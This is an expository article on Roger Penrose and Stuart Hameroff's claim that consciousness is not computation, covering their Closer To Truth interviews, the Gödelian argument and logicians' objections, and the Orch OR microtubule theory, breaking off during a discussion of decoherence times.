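# Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff on Closer To Truth: the case that consciousness is not computation

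## The series, its two guests and what they claim

*Closer To Truth* is an American television and online series in which Robert Lawrence Kuhn interviews scientists, philosophers and theologians about the cosmos, the mind and religion. Two of its returning guests, the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the American anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, argue that conscious understanding is not a kind of computation, which would mean that no computer program could ever be conscious. They attribute conscious understanding to a physical process inside brain cells that physics does not yet describe.

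In Buddha at the Gas Pump's *Robert Lawrence Kuhn Transcript*, an interview for a series about spirituality, Kuhn recalls taking a doctorate in anatomy and brain research at UCLA in the 1960s and hearing nothing about consciousness in four years. *Closer To Truth* first aired in 2000, and by his count he and his colleagues have since made 360 television programmes. His catalogue of theories of consciousness has more than 400 entries. In the interview, he also makes a complaint that bears directly on Penrose and Hameroff's case. He says people who feel certain that AI will become conscious are relying on a theory they rarely state, computational functionalism. This is the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the hardware. A computational functionalist thinks minds are like chess games, which are the same on a wooden board, on a phone or by post because only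 the moves count.

Penrose, born in 1931, is an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford. Closer To Truth's biography, *Roger Penrose*, credits him with proving in 1965 that dying stars can collapse into singularities. He won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2020 for his work on black holes. He set out his view of the mind in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In Penrose (1996), *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, a chapter from a collection of scientists' self-portraits, he recalls that a BBC programme finally moved him to write the first book. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and others had made claims on the programme that he thought outrageous.

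Hameroff came to the question through anaesthesiology. According to the University of Arizona's *Biographical Sketch* (2016), he studied chemistry, physics and mathematics before medicine, joined the university's hospital as an anaesthesiologist in 1977 and co-founded its Center for Consciousness Studies. In a remark reprinted on his University of Arizona press page, he reasons that anaesthetics remove consciousness while sparing much of the brain's other activity, so whatever the drugs act on should point to the mechanism of consciousness. After reading *The Emperor's New Mind*, he wrote to Penrose, and in the mid-1990s the two published their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR).

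### The interviews

Kuhn interviewed Hameroff in 2003, 2014 and 2025, and Penrose in 2007, 2014 and 2025 (Kuhn 2025, *Roger Penrose and Me*). Hameroff's 2003 appearance was in a programme called "Is Consciousness Definable?", with Joseph Bogen, Christof Koch and Leslie Brothers. Kuhn interviewed Hameroff again in April 2014, at the twentieth-anniversary consciousness conference in Tucson. The University of Arizona lists well over a dozen programmes for that interview, including "Quantum Physics of Consciousness", "Physics of Free Will" and "Can Consciousness be Non-Biological?". Kuhn and Hameroff met again at the 2025 conference in Barcelona, where the series recorded enough for several playlists, including "What is Quantum Consciousness?" (Closer To Truth, *The Science of Consciousness Barcelona 2025*).

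The 2025 Penrose interview has six parts. The first is *Roger Penrose on the Deep Nature of Reality*, and the closest to this report's subject is *Roger Penrose on Mind & Consciousness*. The series has also released a separate conversation, *Sir Roger Penrose on Consciousness and New Physics*, about the argument against "strong AI" and whether a computer can duplicate the mind. A third-party listing, Kora Music's *Roger Penrose*, dates the podcast version to December 2022. Kuhn's list does not include that year, so the podcast may carry an older recording.

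### From mathematics to microtubules

Kuhn once asked Penrose whether he was hoping to solve the mysteries of consciousness and quantum mechanics together, like simultaneous equations. As Kuhn reports the exchange, Penrose said that people do accuse him of this, but that the connection is "clearly logical", and then added, "Whether it's taking the logic too far, I don't know." His logic has several steps, and it helps to take them separately because someone can accept one and reject the next.

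Penrose's argument begins with algorithms, which are fixed sets of rules that a machine could follow step by step. Long multiplication is one, and a child who has memorised the steps can get the right product without knowing why carrying the one works. The child lacks what Penrose calls understanding, the conscious grasp of why something is true. He first claims that human understanding is not an algorithm, not even a very long one that the brain has learned by trial and error. He bases this on Gödel's theorem, from which he argues that mathematicians can see truths beyond any fixed set of rules that they trust. He grants that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does, and exempts only the conscious part.

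Penrose calls that part "non-computable", meaning that no algorithm can calculate it, not that it is random or mysterious. His standard illustration is the problem, posed by the mathematician David Hilbert in 1900, of deciding whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is easy for some equations. For example, x² + y² = z² has the solution 3, 4, 5, and x² = 2y² has none apart from zero. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every equation of this kind, even though each one either has a solution or does not. Penrose imagines a toy universe that evolves according to these answers, so that its future would be completely fixed but no computer could predict it.

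Penrose then extends the argument from mathematics to physics. He rejects the conclusion that the mind is not physical, maintaining in the abstract of a 2019 Oxford lecture, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, that what a conscious brain does "is the product of physical laws". If the brain does something non-computable and obeys physics, then physics must have something non-computable in it. Most scientists disagree with him here. Henry Stapp, a physicist who examined the argument in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, describes the mainstream view as holding that computers could in principle simulate the brain's processes to any accuracy, given unlimited time and memory. Penrose therefore looks for physics that nobody has yet formulated, though the need for new physics does not strictly follow from his argument. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022),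 a mathematical paper sympathetic to the idea of a non-computable mind, contains the remark that new physics is "not a logical necessity" for non-computable brain processes, at least as far as anyone now knows.

Where would the new physics be? Penrose (1990), summarising *The Emperor's New Mind* for an audience of brain scientists, argued that non-computable action is likely only where present theory has an important gap, and the gap he has in mind lies in quantum mechanics. A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines several alternatives at once, for instance several positions. Ripples on a pond give a rough picture: drop in two stones and the water carries both sets of rings together, each passing through the other. Nobody ever sees a chair in two places, though. When an experimenter measures a superposed particle, one definite outcome appears, and physicists call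 this change collapse, or state reduction. It is a little like slapping a spinning coin flat on the table, after which it shows heads or tails and no longer a blur of both. (The comparison is loose, since a spinning coin has a definite position at every moment and a superposed particle does not.)

In standard quantum theory, the Schrödinger equation governs the state smoothly and without chance until the measurement, when the theory gives only probabilities. Penrose, in remarks that Kuhn quotes, calls this "the biggest gap in physics". He thinks that superpositions collapse by themselves for a reason connected with gravity, a process he calls objective reduction, and that the outcome looks random but is actually non-computable. He reaches this view by elimination, because he sees nowhere else for non-computability to enter, and he describes his arguments for the link between physics and consciousness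 as negative ones. They show at most that physics has room for non-computability. Physicists may one day close the gap with a computable theory, or find that chance was the right description all along.

Penrose denies that the brain is exactly a quantum computer, and a quantum computer would not be enough for his purposes. It carries out many computations in superposition, which can make it faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer could compute anything it can, given enough time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a critic, makes the same point in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*: a quantum computer "would be much weaker than he wants".

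Finally, the theory needs a place in the brain where quantum behaviour can survive. The difficulty is decoherence, the loss of a system's quantum behaviour through contact with its surroundings. It resembles heavy rain on a pond, which quickly destroys the pattern made by two sets of ripples although the water keeps moving. The brain is warm, wet and crowded, so decoherence there should be fast. Nerve signals are hopeless candidates because each one disturbs a great deal of the material around it, and Kuhn quotes Penrose conceding that *The Emperor's New Mind* "was a failure in that particular respect".

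Hameroff's letter suggested a smaller structure to Penrose, the microtubule. This is a hollow tube, about 25 nanometres across, with a wall made of a protein called tubulin. Microtubules support a cell roughly as poles support a tent, and they also serve as tracks along which the cell moves its cargo. Neurons are full of them. Penrose thought there was a good chance that quantum activity could survive inside them, but he also needed it to extend from one neuron to the next across large areas of the brain, which is a much stronger requirement. Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, describes consciousness as deriving from "quantum computations in microtubules". According to Hameroff and Penrose (2014), the conscious moment comes when the quantum computation ends in collapse, which is how the phrase fits with the claim that consciousness is not computation.

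The argument implies that a device that only runs algorithms is not conscious. This conclusion depends far more on the opening claim about understanding than on the claims about tubes or gravity. It also needs another assumption. Gödel's theorem concerns mathematics, so even a flawless argument from it would cover only mathematical understanding. To extend it to the taste of coffee or the pain of a burn, one has to assume that consciousness is unified, so that if one part is beyond computation, the rest is too. The conclusion doesn't rule out every artificial mind, since someone might build a device that used the right kind of collapse. Hameroff seems to leave that open. On another podcast, Diamond Mind, in April 2025, he said silicon computers cannot be conscious because they lack quantum properties found in carbon-based structures, and suggested that quantum computers made of organic molecules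 might be the future. He objects there to the material, whereas Penrose objects to algorithms in any material.

So one step can fail without the others failing. If biologists showed that microtubules do nothing quantum, the argument from Gödel would be no stronger or weaker, and Penrose could look for another site. The physical and biological proposals could also survive, up to a point, if the argument from Gödel failed. When nine critics responded to *Shadows of the Mind*, nearly all of them attacked the logic, naturally assuming that the physics and biology would fall with it. Penrose (1996), replying in the journal *Psyche*, did not entirely agree, because he thought there were strong reasons of other kinds for those proposals. Aaronson's essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) likewise treats Penrose's view as three related ideas, "all of them extremely controversial".

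### Positions A to D

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose sorted opinions about computing and awareness into four positions:

- **A.** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- **B.** Awareness comes from the brain's physical action. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not be aware.
- **C.** Awareness comes from the brain's physical action, and no computer could even simulate that action properly.
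- **D.** Science cannot explain awareness at all, whether in physical, computational or any other terms.

Position A is computational functionalism under another name. Aaronson assigns B to the philosopher John Searle and, with some mischief, D to 99% of everyone who has ever lived. Penrose holds C. (The joint review by Hameroff and Penrose has a different list that also runs A, B, C. In that one B is dualism or spirituality, so the letters do not carry over.)

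The choice between B and C matters a great deal for AI. B does not imply any difference in behaviour, so a machine that did everything a person does would not be evidence against it. C is riskier, because if no computer can properly simulate a conscious brain, there ought to be something that people can do and programs cannot.

Aaronson doubts that Penrose keeps to C. A table of a given person's replies to every question anyone could ask them in a million years would be finite, so a computer could in principle store it and answer exactly as the person would. By Aaronson's account, Penrose concedes this in *Shadows of the Mind* but says the table would not be a proper simulation, because there would be no reason to believe that any given statement in it was true. Aaronson sees this as a retreat from C to B, because Penrose now accepts that the machine behaves correctly and objects to what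 is inside it. Aaronson suggests that Penrose could instead require a proper simulation to be far shorter than a list of all possible conversations. But then the question is how large a program has to be, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that.

Penrose can partly answer this. Non-computability is a property of endless families of questions, such as all of Hilbert's equations taken together, and no finite table covers an endless family. But no mathematician answers an endless family of questions either. Over an actual lifetime of mathematics, a large enough machine could give all the same answers as a person who fits C's description.

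## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem and the logicians' replies

Penrose learned Gödel's theorem in 1952 or 1953, in a logic course at Cambridge that he attended out of general interest while starting research in algebraic geometry. He says that until then he had leaned towards strong AI, the view that the right program would have a mind, and had been bothered that some mathematical truths might be forever beyond human reason. The lecturer, a logician named Steen, presented the theorem in a way that led him to the opposite conclusion, that anyone who trusts a set of rules can see a truth that the rules do not yield. In a 2017 Nautilus interview, *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*, he calls this "an absolutely stunning revelation".

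### What Gödel proved

Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction for the whole numbers. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, sets out the exact conditions. Let F be any formal system that contains Peano arithmetic (a much weaker arithmetic is actually enough). Gödel showed how to write down a statement about whole numbers, G(F), such that:

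- if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F does not prove G(F);
- if F is ω-consistent, then F does not prove the negation of G(F) either.

A system is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves of each individual number (0, 1, 2 and so on) that it lacks the property. Penrose's argument does not require ω-consistency.

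Gödel built G(F) so that it is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. If F is consistent, it contains no such proof, so G(F) is true but not provable in F. Adding G(F) to the axioms does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has a Gödel statement of its own. Elementary arithmetic is enough to prove that G(F) is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, so a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

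### The argument in terms of computations

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose uses a version that goes back to Alan Turing, about computations that never halt. One example is a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. The search would run forever, and we know this without running it because we understand why the sum of two even numbers is always even.

Number all the programs that take a single whole number as input, and write C(q, n) for program q running on input n. Now suppose that mathematicians could pack all their ways of showing that a computation never halts into one procedure, A. Given q and n, A halts if it establishes that C(q, n) never halts. It may fail to reach an answer in many cases, but assume that it is sound, so that it never halts wrongly. Then:

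1. If A(q, n) halts, C(q, n) never halts.
2. Set q equal to n. If A(n, n) halts, C(n, n) never halts.
3. A(n, n) depends on only one number, n, so it is itself one of the programs on the list. Call its number k. Then A(n, n) is the same computation as C(k, n), whatever n is.
4. Set n equal to k. Now A(k, k) is the same computation as C(k, k).
5. By step 2, if A(k, k) halts, then C(k, k) never halts. But they are one computation, so if it halted it would never halt. Therefore it never halts.

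We have shown that C(k, k) never halts, but A cannot show this because it would have to halt on (k, k) to do so.

Given the code for A, a program could work out k and print the statement that C(k, k) never halts. The mathematician adds the knowledge that A is sound, which step 1 depends on. Penrose stresses this point in the University of Oxford's *Consciousness and Computability* (2012), an interview unconnected with *Closer To Truth*, where he says that "my very trust in the rules" lets him go beyond them.

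Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to establish what is true. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had already argued in a 1961 paper that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is not a machine (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*). Penrose words his conclusion more carefully, and in 1996 he remarked that none of the nine critics in *Psyche* had disputed it. The quarrel is over the word "knowably". An algorithm could still produce our mathematics if it were unsound, or if it were sound but we could not know it.

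### Mistakes, and algorithms nobody can follow

According to Penrose in the University of Oxford interview, Turing's answer was that human reasoning is unsound because people make mistakes. Gödel's theorem places no limit on a machine that sometimes gives wrong answers, and we might be machines of that sort. Penrose doubts that our mistakes give us an advantage over computers, since it is easy to make a computer err. He accepts that mathematicians often go wrong, but says they can normally find and correct their errors given enough time, and his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. When one critic brought up Alfred Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem, Penrose replied that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the proof that Appel and Haken completed in 1976. He added that if mathematical reasoning were unsound even in principle, science would fail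 too.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in his review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, agreed that people correct themselves. But he pointed out that simulating someone who changes their mind requires a program that can change its answers, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. For example, a program could first answer that a given computation will never halt, then run the computation and change its answer if it does halt. It settles on the right answer in every case, which is impossible for a program that cannot change its first answer. An observer could not be sure that the program's answer was final, but the same is true of a mathematician's published proof.

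In his own defence, Penrose allows that real mathematicians might conceivably be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He then asks how mere computers could get closer and closer to a non-computable ideal. The self-correcting program does this. So the fact that mathematicians get closer to the ideal is no evidence that they aren't computers, though it doesn't follow that they work the way the program does.

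Putnam's main objection grants that our mathematical reasoning is sound. Our mathematical ability might come from a program that would fill a volume the size of the New York telephone book. Every rule that mathematicians consciously rely on might be obviously sound, and the program might generate exactly those rules, yet nobody could tell this from the code. Penrose would then be right that we do not use a knowably sound algorithm, but the mind would still be a computer. According to Putnam, Penrose considered an algorithm simple enough to grasp and one too complex for anybody to write down, and missed the possibility of code that we could write down but not follow. Putnam called the book "a sad episode in our current intellectual life".

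Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, made a similar point with neural networks in mind. Penrose had argued that if we are a formal system, we should be able to examine its axioms and rules one at a time and see that each is sound. But a simulation of a whole brain would not come as a list of axioms. Logicians can always construct a formal system that yields the same statements as the simulation, but its rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, and we have no reason to expect that we could check them by inspection.

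One of Penrose's two answers is about evolution. The algorithm would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our remote ancestors gained nothing from being good at that. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which later turned out to work on mathematics too. This is plausible, but many general capacities are useful far outside the conditions that produced them, and whether understanding is computational is still in dispute. Penrose calls the hidden algorithm "very far-fetched" but not illogical, so at this stage he is arguing from probability and no longer proving a theorem.

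His other answer concerns machines that people build. People might be unable to follow a mathematical robot's finished program, especially if it came out of neural networks or simulated evolution, but the robot's makers would know the procedures that produced it. Penrose argues that one could use those procedures to construct a formal system covering everything the robot would ever firmly assert. The robot could study that system too, and in a dialogue in *Shadows of the Mind* one does. It concludes that only God could have planted its algorithm, through the chance elements in its design, and goes mad. The reasoning that drives it mad is a separate argument, which most reviewers overlooked.

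### Feferman's corrections

Feferman was unusual among the critics because he, like Penrose, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. But he thought Gödel's theorem did not support that opinion.

Feferman found several technical errors in the book. Penrose had written, for example, that if F is consistent then it stays consistent when one adds G(F) as an axiom. A counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But adding the statement that the new system is consistent creates a contradiction, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent too. The example also shows that a consistent system can prove falsehoods. Penrose had also confused consistency with ω-consistency throughout. He accepted the corrections, fixed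 the worst errors in later printings and said that they left his argument intact. Feferman agreed that the errors alone did not defeat the argument.

Feferman's deeper doubt was about treating mathematicians as formal systems. A machine looking for a proof in F could generate every proof in turn until one ended with the right statement. People instead find proofs by guesswork, analogy and insight, and only at the end do they have something a machine could check. Feferman therefore agreed with Penrose that understanding is essential to how mathematicians work. But he did not think this ruled out a machine producing the same theorems by other means, and he found the attempt to rule it out using Gödel's theorem a distraction. He also questioned whether we have to grasp the meaning of a whole system to know that it is consistent. Logicians have often shown that one system is consistent if another,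 more trustworthy one is.

### "Suppose I am F"

The overlooked argument is Penrose's attempt to get round the telephone book. Let "I am F" be short for "the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use". A mathematician who is shown F, and has no idea whether she is F, can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
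2. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F′. On my supposition the added statement is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. Then G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just shown that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If F captures all my reasoning, F can show this too. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove G(F′).
5. This contradicts step 3. So I am not F, and the same reasoning works for any other formal system.

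She needs to be sure only that her own methods are sound, and never has to understand how F works. Chalmers thought this argument was much better than the earlier one and could not see an obvious flaw in it.

He eventually blamed her confidence in her own consistency. Suppose someone can do arithmetic, draws the obvious consequences of her beliefs, is aware of what she believes, and is certain that her beliefs are consistent. By Gödel's method she can construct a sentence S that is true exactly when she does not believe S. If she believed S, she would believe both that she believes it and that she does not, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. Since she is certain that they are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S. But this conclusion implies that S is true, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

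This can happen even if she is not a computer. Chalmers, who credits the idea to Daryl McCullough and a result of the logician Martin Löb, infers that Penrose found a real contradiction but blamed the wrong assumption. Chalmers instead rejects the assumption that we can be unassailably certain we are sound, though we may well be.

Penrose replied in 1996 that to a mathematician this is an odd way out, because the whole point of a proof is to make us believe its conclusion. He thought the paradox arose from letting the reasoner judge any sentence at all. He said his own argument concerned only "P-sentences", each of which states that a particular computation never halts. A being that asserted all the true P-sentences and nothing else could privately be quite sure that everything it asserted was true. No contradiction would follow, because the troublesome sentence S is not a P-sentence, so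 the being would never have to assert or deny it. Penrose compared this with set theory, where one can reason safely about sets, and about sets of sets, but not about the set of all sets.

The reply shows that trusting oneself is not always paradoxical. It is less clear whether it rescues the argument, because "I am F" is not a P-sentence, and the argument needs the mathematician to reason from it and about the truth of what follows from it. Penrose wrote that he would like to hear a professional logician's view. He also said that the new argument had never been his real reason for rejecting computationalism, since the simple version he had heard at Cambridge was enough for him.

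### Koellner's formal analysis

Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, started with the simple version. He wrote down explicit axioms for what an idealised human mathematician can prove, and made them as generous to Penrose as he could. The idealised mathematician never proves a falsehood. She knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe, and whenever she can prove something she can also prove that she can. Earlier theorems by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson then settle what follows from these axioms:

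- There is no machine of which she can know that it proves exactly what she can prove.
- It is consistent with the axioms that some machine does prove exactly what she can prove.
- It is even consistent with the axioms that she knows that some such machine exists.

The difference is like that between knowing that some lottery ticket will win and knowing which one will. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had shown only that we cannot know which machine we are.

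Penrose cannot assume that an ideal mathematician could tell whether any given system is sound. Koellner tests this assumption with a system made of Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. The system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. An ideal mathematician might still have been able to find out. But someone who could settle the consistency of every system would already have a non-computable power, and Penrose is trying to prove that she has such a power.

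In the sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner turned to the "I am F" argument. The argument needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences which themselves mention truth, and such a notion leads to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Gödel had hoped that once logicians resolved these paradoxes, a proof that the mind is not a machine would follow. Koellner built a system, DTK, that handles such sentences without contradiction, and Penrose's argument is invalid in it. No other argument within DTK can prove or refute the claim that the mind can prove more than any machine, even under stronger assumptions about what the mathematician can prove.

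A result like this depends on the system one chooses, and Corradini and Galvan (2022) contest part of it in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. Koellner had rejected two steps of the argument because they use formulas that DTK leaves without a definite truth value. Corradini and Galvan interpret those formulas so that both steps become legitimate, but still find the argument partly inconclusive. In *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, Johannes Stern concludes that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. He finds a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the resulting argument intuitively implausible. Nobody has yet turned the "I am F" argument into a convincing proof, though it isn't a simple blunder.

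### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*A short note on the significance of the Penrose-halting theorem* (2025), which the Association for Symbolic Logic published that December, examines whether the person and the machine in the halting argument face the same task. We tell the person that A is sound, and she infers that C(k, k) never halts, but we give the machine only the number k. For a fair comparison, we would have to give the person only a number too and let her work out whether it comes from a sound procedure. The note proves that no machine can do this in every case, so if we assume that people can, we have assumed that they are not machines. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised essentially the same objection against Lucas in 1967, but the note ties it to the exact steps of Penrose's derivation.

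*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, summarizes the argument sympathetically but leaves the same gap. It treats the argument as a direct challenge to computational functionalism. It starts from the fact that insightful people can intuit the consistency of "many" formal systems, and concludes that we can know something beyond almost any consistent system we are given. But the systems people have intuited to be consistent are mostly ones designed to be understood, and a program copied from a brain would be nothing like them. Others have taken the theorem as a limit on AI without claiming any human advantage. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) explicitly sets aside the aim of separating human reasoning from that of AI systems.

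*Provability of Consistency* (November 2026) offers a more radical reply, arguing that logicians have misread Gödel's second theorem. Peano arithmetic cannot prove the single statement that usually stands for its consistency, but the paper argues that this statement is stronger than consistency requires. Hilbert's sense of consistency concerns the derivations that one can actually write down, and according to the paper, Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in that sense. Machines would then face no special barrier to verifying their own consistency. This counts against versions of Penrose's argument in which people know that a system is consistent and the system cannot prove it. It does less damage to the halting version, which doesn't mention consistency. A still fails to establish that C(k, k) never halts, however one defines consistency.

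### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Penrose. Suppose some machine proves exactly what an ideal human mathematician could prove. Since she proves only truths, the machine is sound, so by the incompleteness theorem there is a true statement it cannot prove. Nor can it prove the statement's negation, which is false. The mathematician can prove only what the machine can, so she can never prove or disprove the statement either. Therefore, either the human mind surpasses every machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical questions that no human proof could decide, or both.

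Koellner confirmed that this "either/or" is provable in both of his systems, so Gödel had good reason to call it a mathematically established fact. The undecidable questions can be as simple as those in Hilbert's problem about whole-number solutions to equations. Penrose admitted in 1996 that, in those terms, a machine matching all of human mathematics did not seem out of the question. He argued against it on the grounds that such a machine was unlikely ever to have come about.

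Feferman, borrowing from the logician George Boolos, added that it is far from obvious what it would mean for somebody's mind to "be" a particular machine. Real mathematicians are also very different from the ideal one, because they make mistakes, forget things and die. Even for the ideal mathematician, Gödel's theorem would establish Penrose's conclusion only if human proof could eventually settle every such equation, which Gödel believed but did not claim to have proved.

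## The microtubule theory from 1992 to 2026

When Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989, he had not found a part of the brain where his non-computable physics could work. He later told Kuhn that a firing neuron leaves "no chance of keeping quantum coherence", the orderly relation between the alternatives in a superposition. He says he had never heard of microtubules until Hameroff wrote to him about them. They appealed to him because they are much smaller than neurons and very symmetrical.

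As a medical student in the early 1970s, Hameroff worked in a cancer laboratory, where he studied how microtubules separate the chromosomes of a dividing cell and began to wonder whether they processed information. By the 1980s he thought of them as molecular computers. His 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* suggested downloading consciousness into arrays of microtubules, an idea much closer to computational functionalism than to Penrose's view. In *Consciousness and Orch OR*, Hameroff recalls that someone then asked him how this information processing would explain consciousness. He had no answer, and the person told him to read Penrose. He and Penrose met in 1992.

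### Why ordinary quantum mechanics is not enough

Penrose needs a new rule for collapse, one with non-computable outcomes, because ordinary quantum mechanics in the microtubules would not be enough for his argument. A computer can solve the Schrödinger equation, given enough time, and a computer connected to a Geiger counter can match the randomness of textbook collapse. Randomness also wouldn't help a mathematician see that a computation never halts. Penrose was defending this reasoning when Kuhn asked whether he meant to solve two mysteries at once.

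He looks for the missing rule in gravity. In Einstein's general relativity, mass curves the space and time around it, so an object in a superposition of two places would curve them in two different ways at once. Penrose argues that such a state is unstable and collapses by itself. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, give its average lifetime as

τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a rigid object, E_G is the energy needed to pull two copies of it apart, against their mutual gravity, from the same position to the two positions in the superposition. E_G is larger for a heavier object or a wider separation, so the superposition collapses sooner. By their estimates, a single isolated electron might stay in superposition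 for thousands of years or more, while a ten-kilogram cat in a superposition of alive and dead would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier proposed a similar scheme, so physicists often name the formula after both him and Penrose.

The formula contains nothing non-computable. In the 2014 version, the moment of collapse is random, like the decay of a radioactive atom, and τ is only an average. In *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025), Sergi, Messina and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, describe the underlying law as deterministic and non-computable, but they add that nobody has formulated it yet. So an experiment could confirm the formula exactly without showing that collapse does anything a computer can't.

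### From tubulin to a conscious moment

A neuron contains about a billion tubulins, usually arranged in 13 columns around each microtubule. Orch OR turns them into a conscious moment in five steps:

1. **Superposition.** Each tubulin has two possible states and can be in both at once. In the 1990s these were two shapes of the protein, but changing shape takes energy and produces heat. Hameroff and Penrose now use the directions of tiny electric or magnetic dipoles in rings of electrons inside the protein. A shift in the electrons can move nearby atomic nuclei by a few femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), roughly the width of a nucleus. This matters because the nuclei carry nearly all the mass.
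2. **Orchestration.** Signals from synapses, and proteins attached to the microtubules, arrange the states so that they carry information about what the brain is doing. The tubulins become entangled, meaning that they share a single quantum state, which may extend into neighbouring neurons. While the superposition lasts, it carries out a quantum computation.
3. **Threshold.** If the surroundings don't interfere, the superposition lasts until the time τ that its E_G allows.
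4. **Collapse.** The whole shared state collapses at once, and every tubulin in it ends up in one definite state.
5. **Conscious moment.** The collapse is a moment of experience, and the states it leaves behind influence whether the neurons fire.

According to Hameroff and Penrose, every collapse in nature has a tiny element of experience, even in a rock. Sergi and colleagues compare these elements to the notes of musicians tuning up separately, which orchestration turns into music. The theory reverses an older idea, associated with the physicist Eugene Wigner, that a conscious observer causes the collapse. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist who has been a guest on *Closer To Truth*, is closer to Wigner's view. He and Andrea Roli proposed in 2023 that the mind turns quantum possibilities into actual events.

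The tubulins need to be isolated from their surroundings for two reasons. Stray molecules that become entangled with them add their own mass to the superposition and bring on the collapse too early. These molecules also make the outcome of the collapse random, and Hameroff and Penrose accept that this would completely hide any non-computable influence. So a microtubule that was slightly exposed to its surroundings would not produce the non-computable behavior Penrose needs, even if its tubulins were in superposition.

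The fifth step is an assumption. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, ask which collapse would go with the redness of red, and why 40 collapses a second should feel like a smooth stream rather than a flicker. They find no complete answer in the theory. They also cite the philosopher John Searle, another of Kuhn's guests, who warned in a 1997 book that quantum physics is no cure-all for the problem of experience. Most theories of consciousness share this problem, but Orch OR's proponents often present it as doing better.

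### The sum for 25 milliseconds

Hameroff and Penrose originally took the length of a conscious moment from brain waves. Electrical activity at about 40 cycles a second is one of the better-known correlates of consciousness, and one cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. The formula then gives

E_G ≈ ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/(0.025) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules

A rough calculation shows how many tubulins this takes. Separating two copies of a carbon nucleus by about its own radius r, 2.5 femtometres, takes around Gm²/r of energy, or 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, where G is Newton's gravitational constant and m is the mass of the nucleus. A tubulin has about the mass of 9,000 carbon atoms, so it contributes about 10⁻⁴³ joules, and the total requires some 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose's own figure is 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close for such a rough calculation. According to McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements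 refuted the Orch OR theory?*, they spread these over about 20,000 neurons, which gives a million per neuron, or one in every thousand of the neuron's tubulins.

Penrose and Hameroff have since moved away from a fixed 25 milliseconds. In the 2014 version, collapses can happen ten million times a second, so a superposition has to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds. The slower brain waves would then be beats between slightly different microtubule frequencies, like the throb of two guitar strings slightly out of tune. The shorter time is easier to reach, but a shorter τ means a larger E_G, which makes the required size much harder to reach. Ma and Wang put the number of tubulins at about 10¹⁵, equal to all the tubulin in a million neurons.

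### How long could coherence last?

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would decohere in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The original theory needed one to last 250 billion times longer. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that he had calculated the wrong thing, and their own estimate was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. (Later summaries, including Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, put the lower end at 10⁻⁶.)

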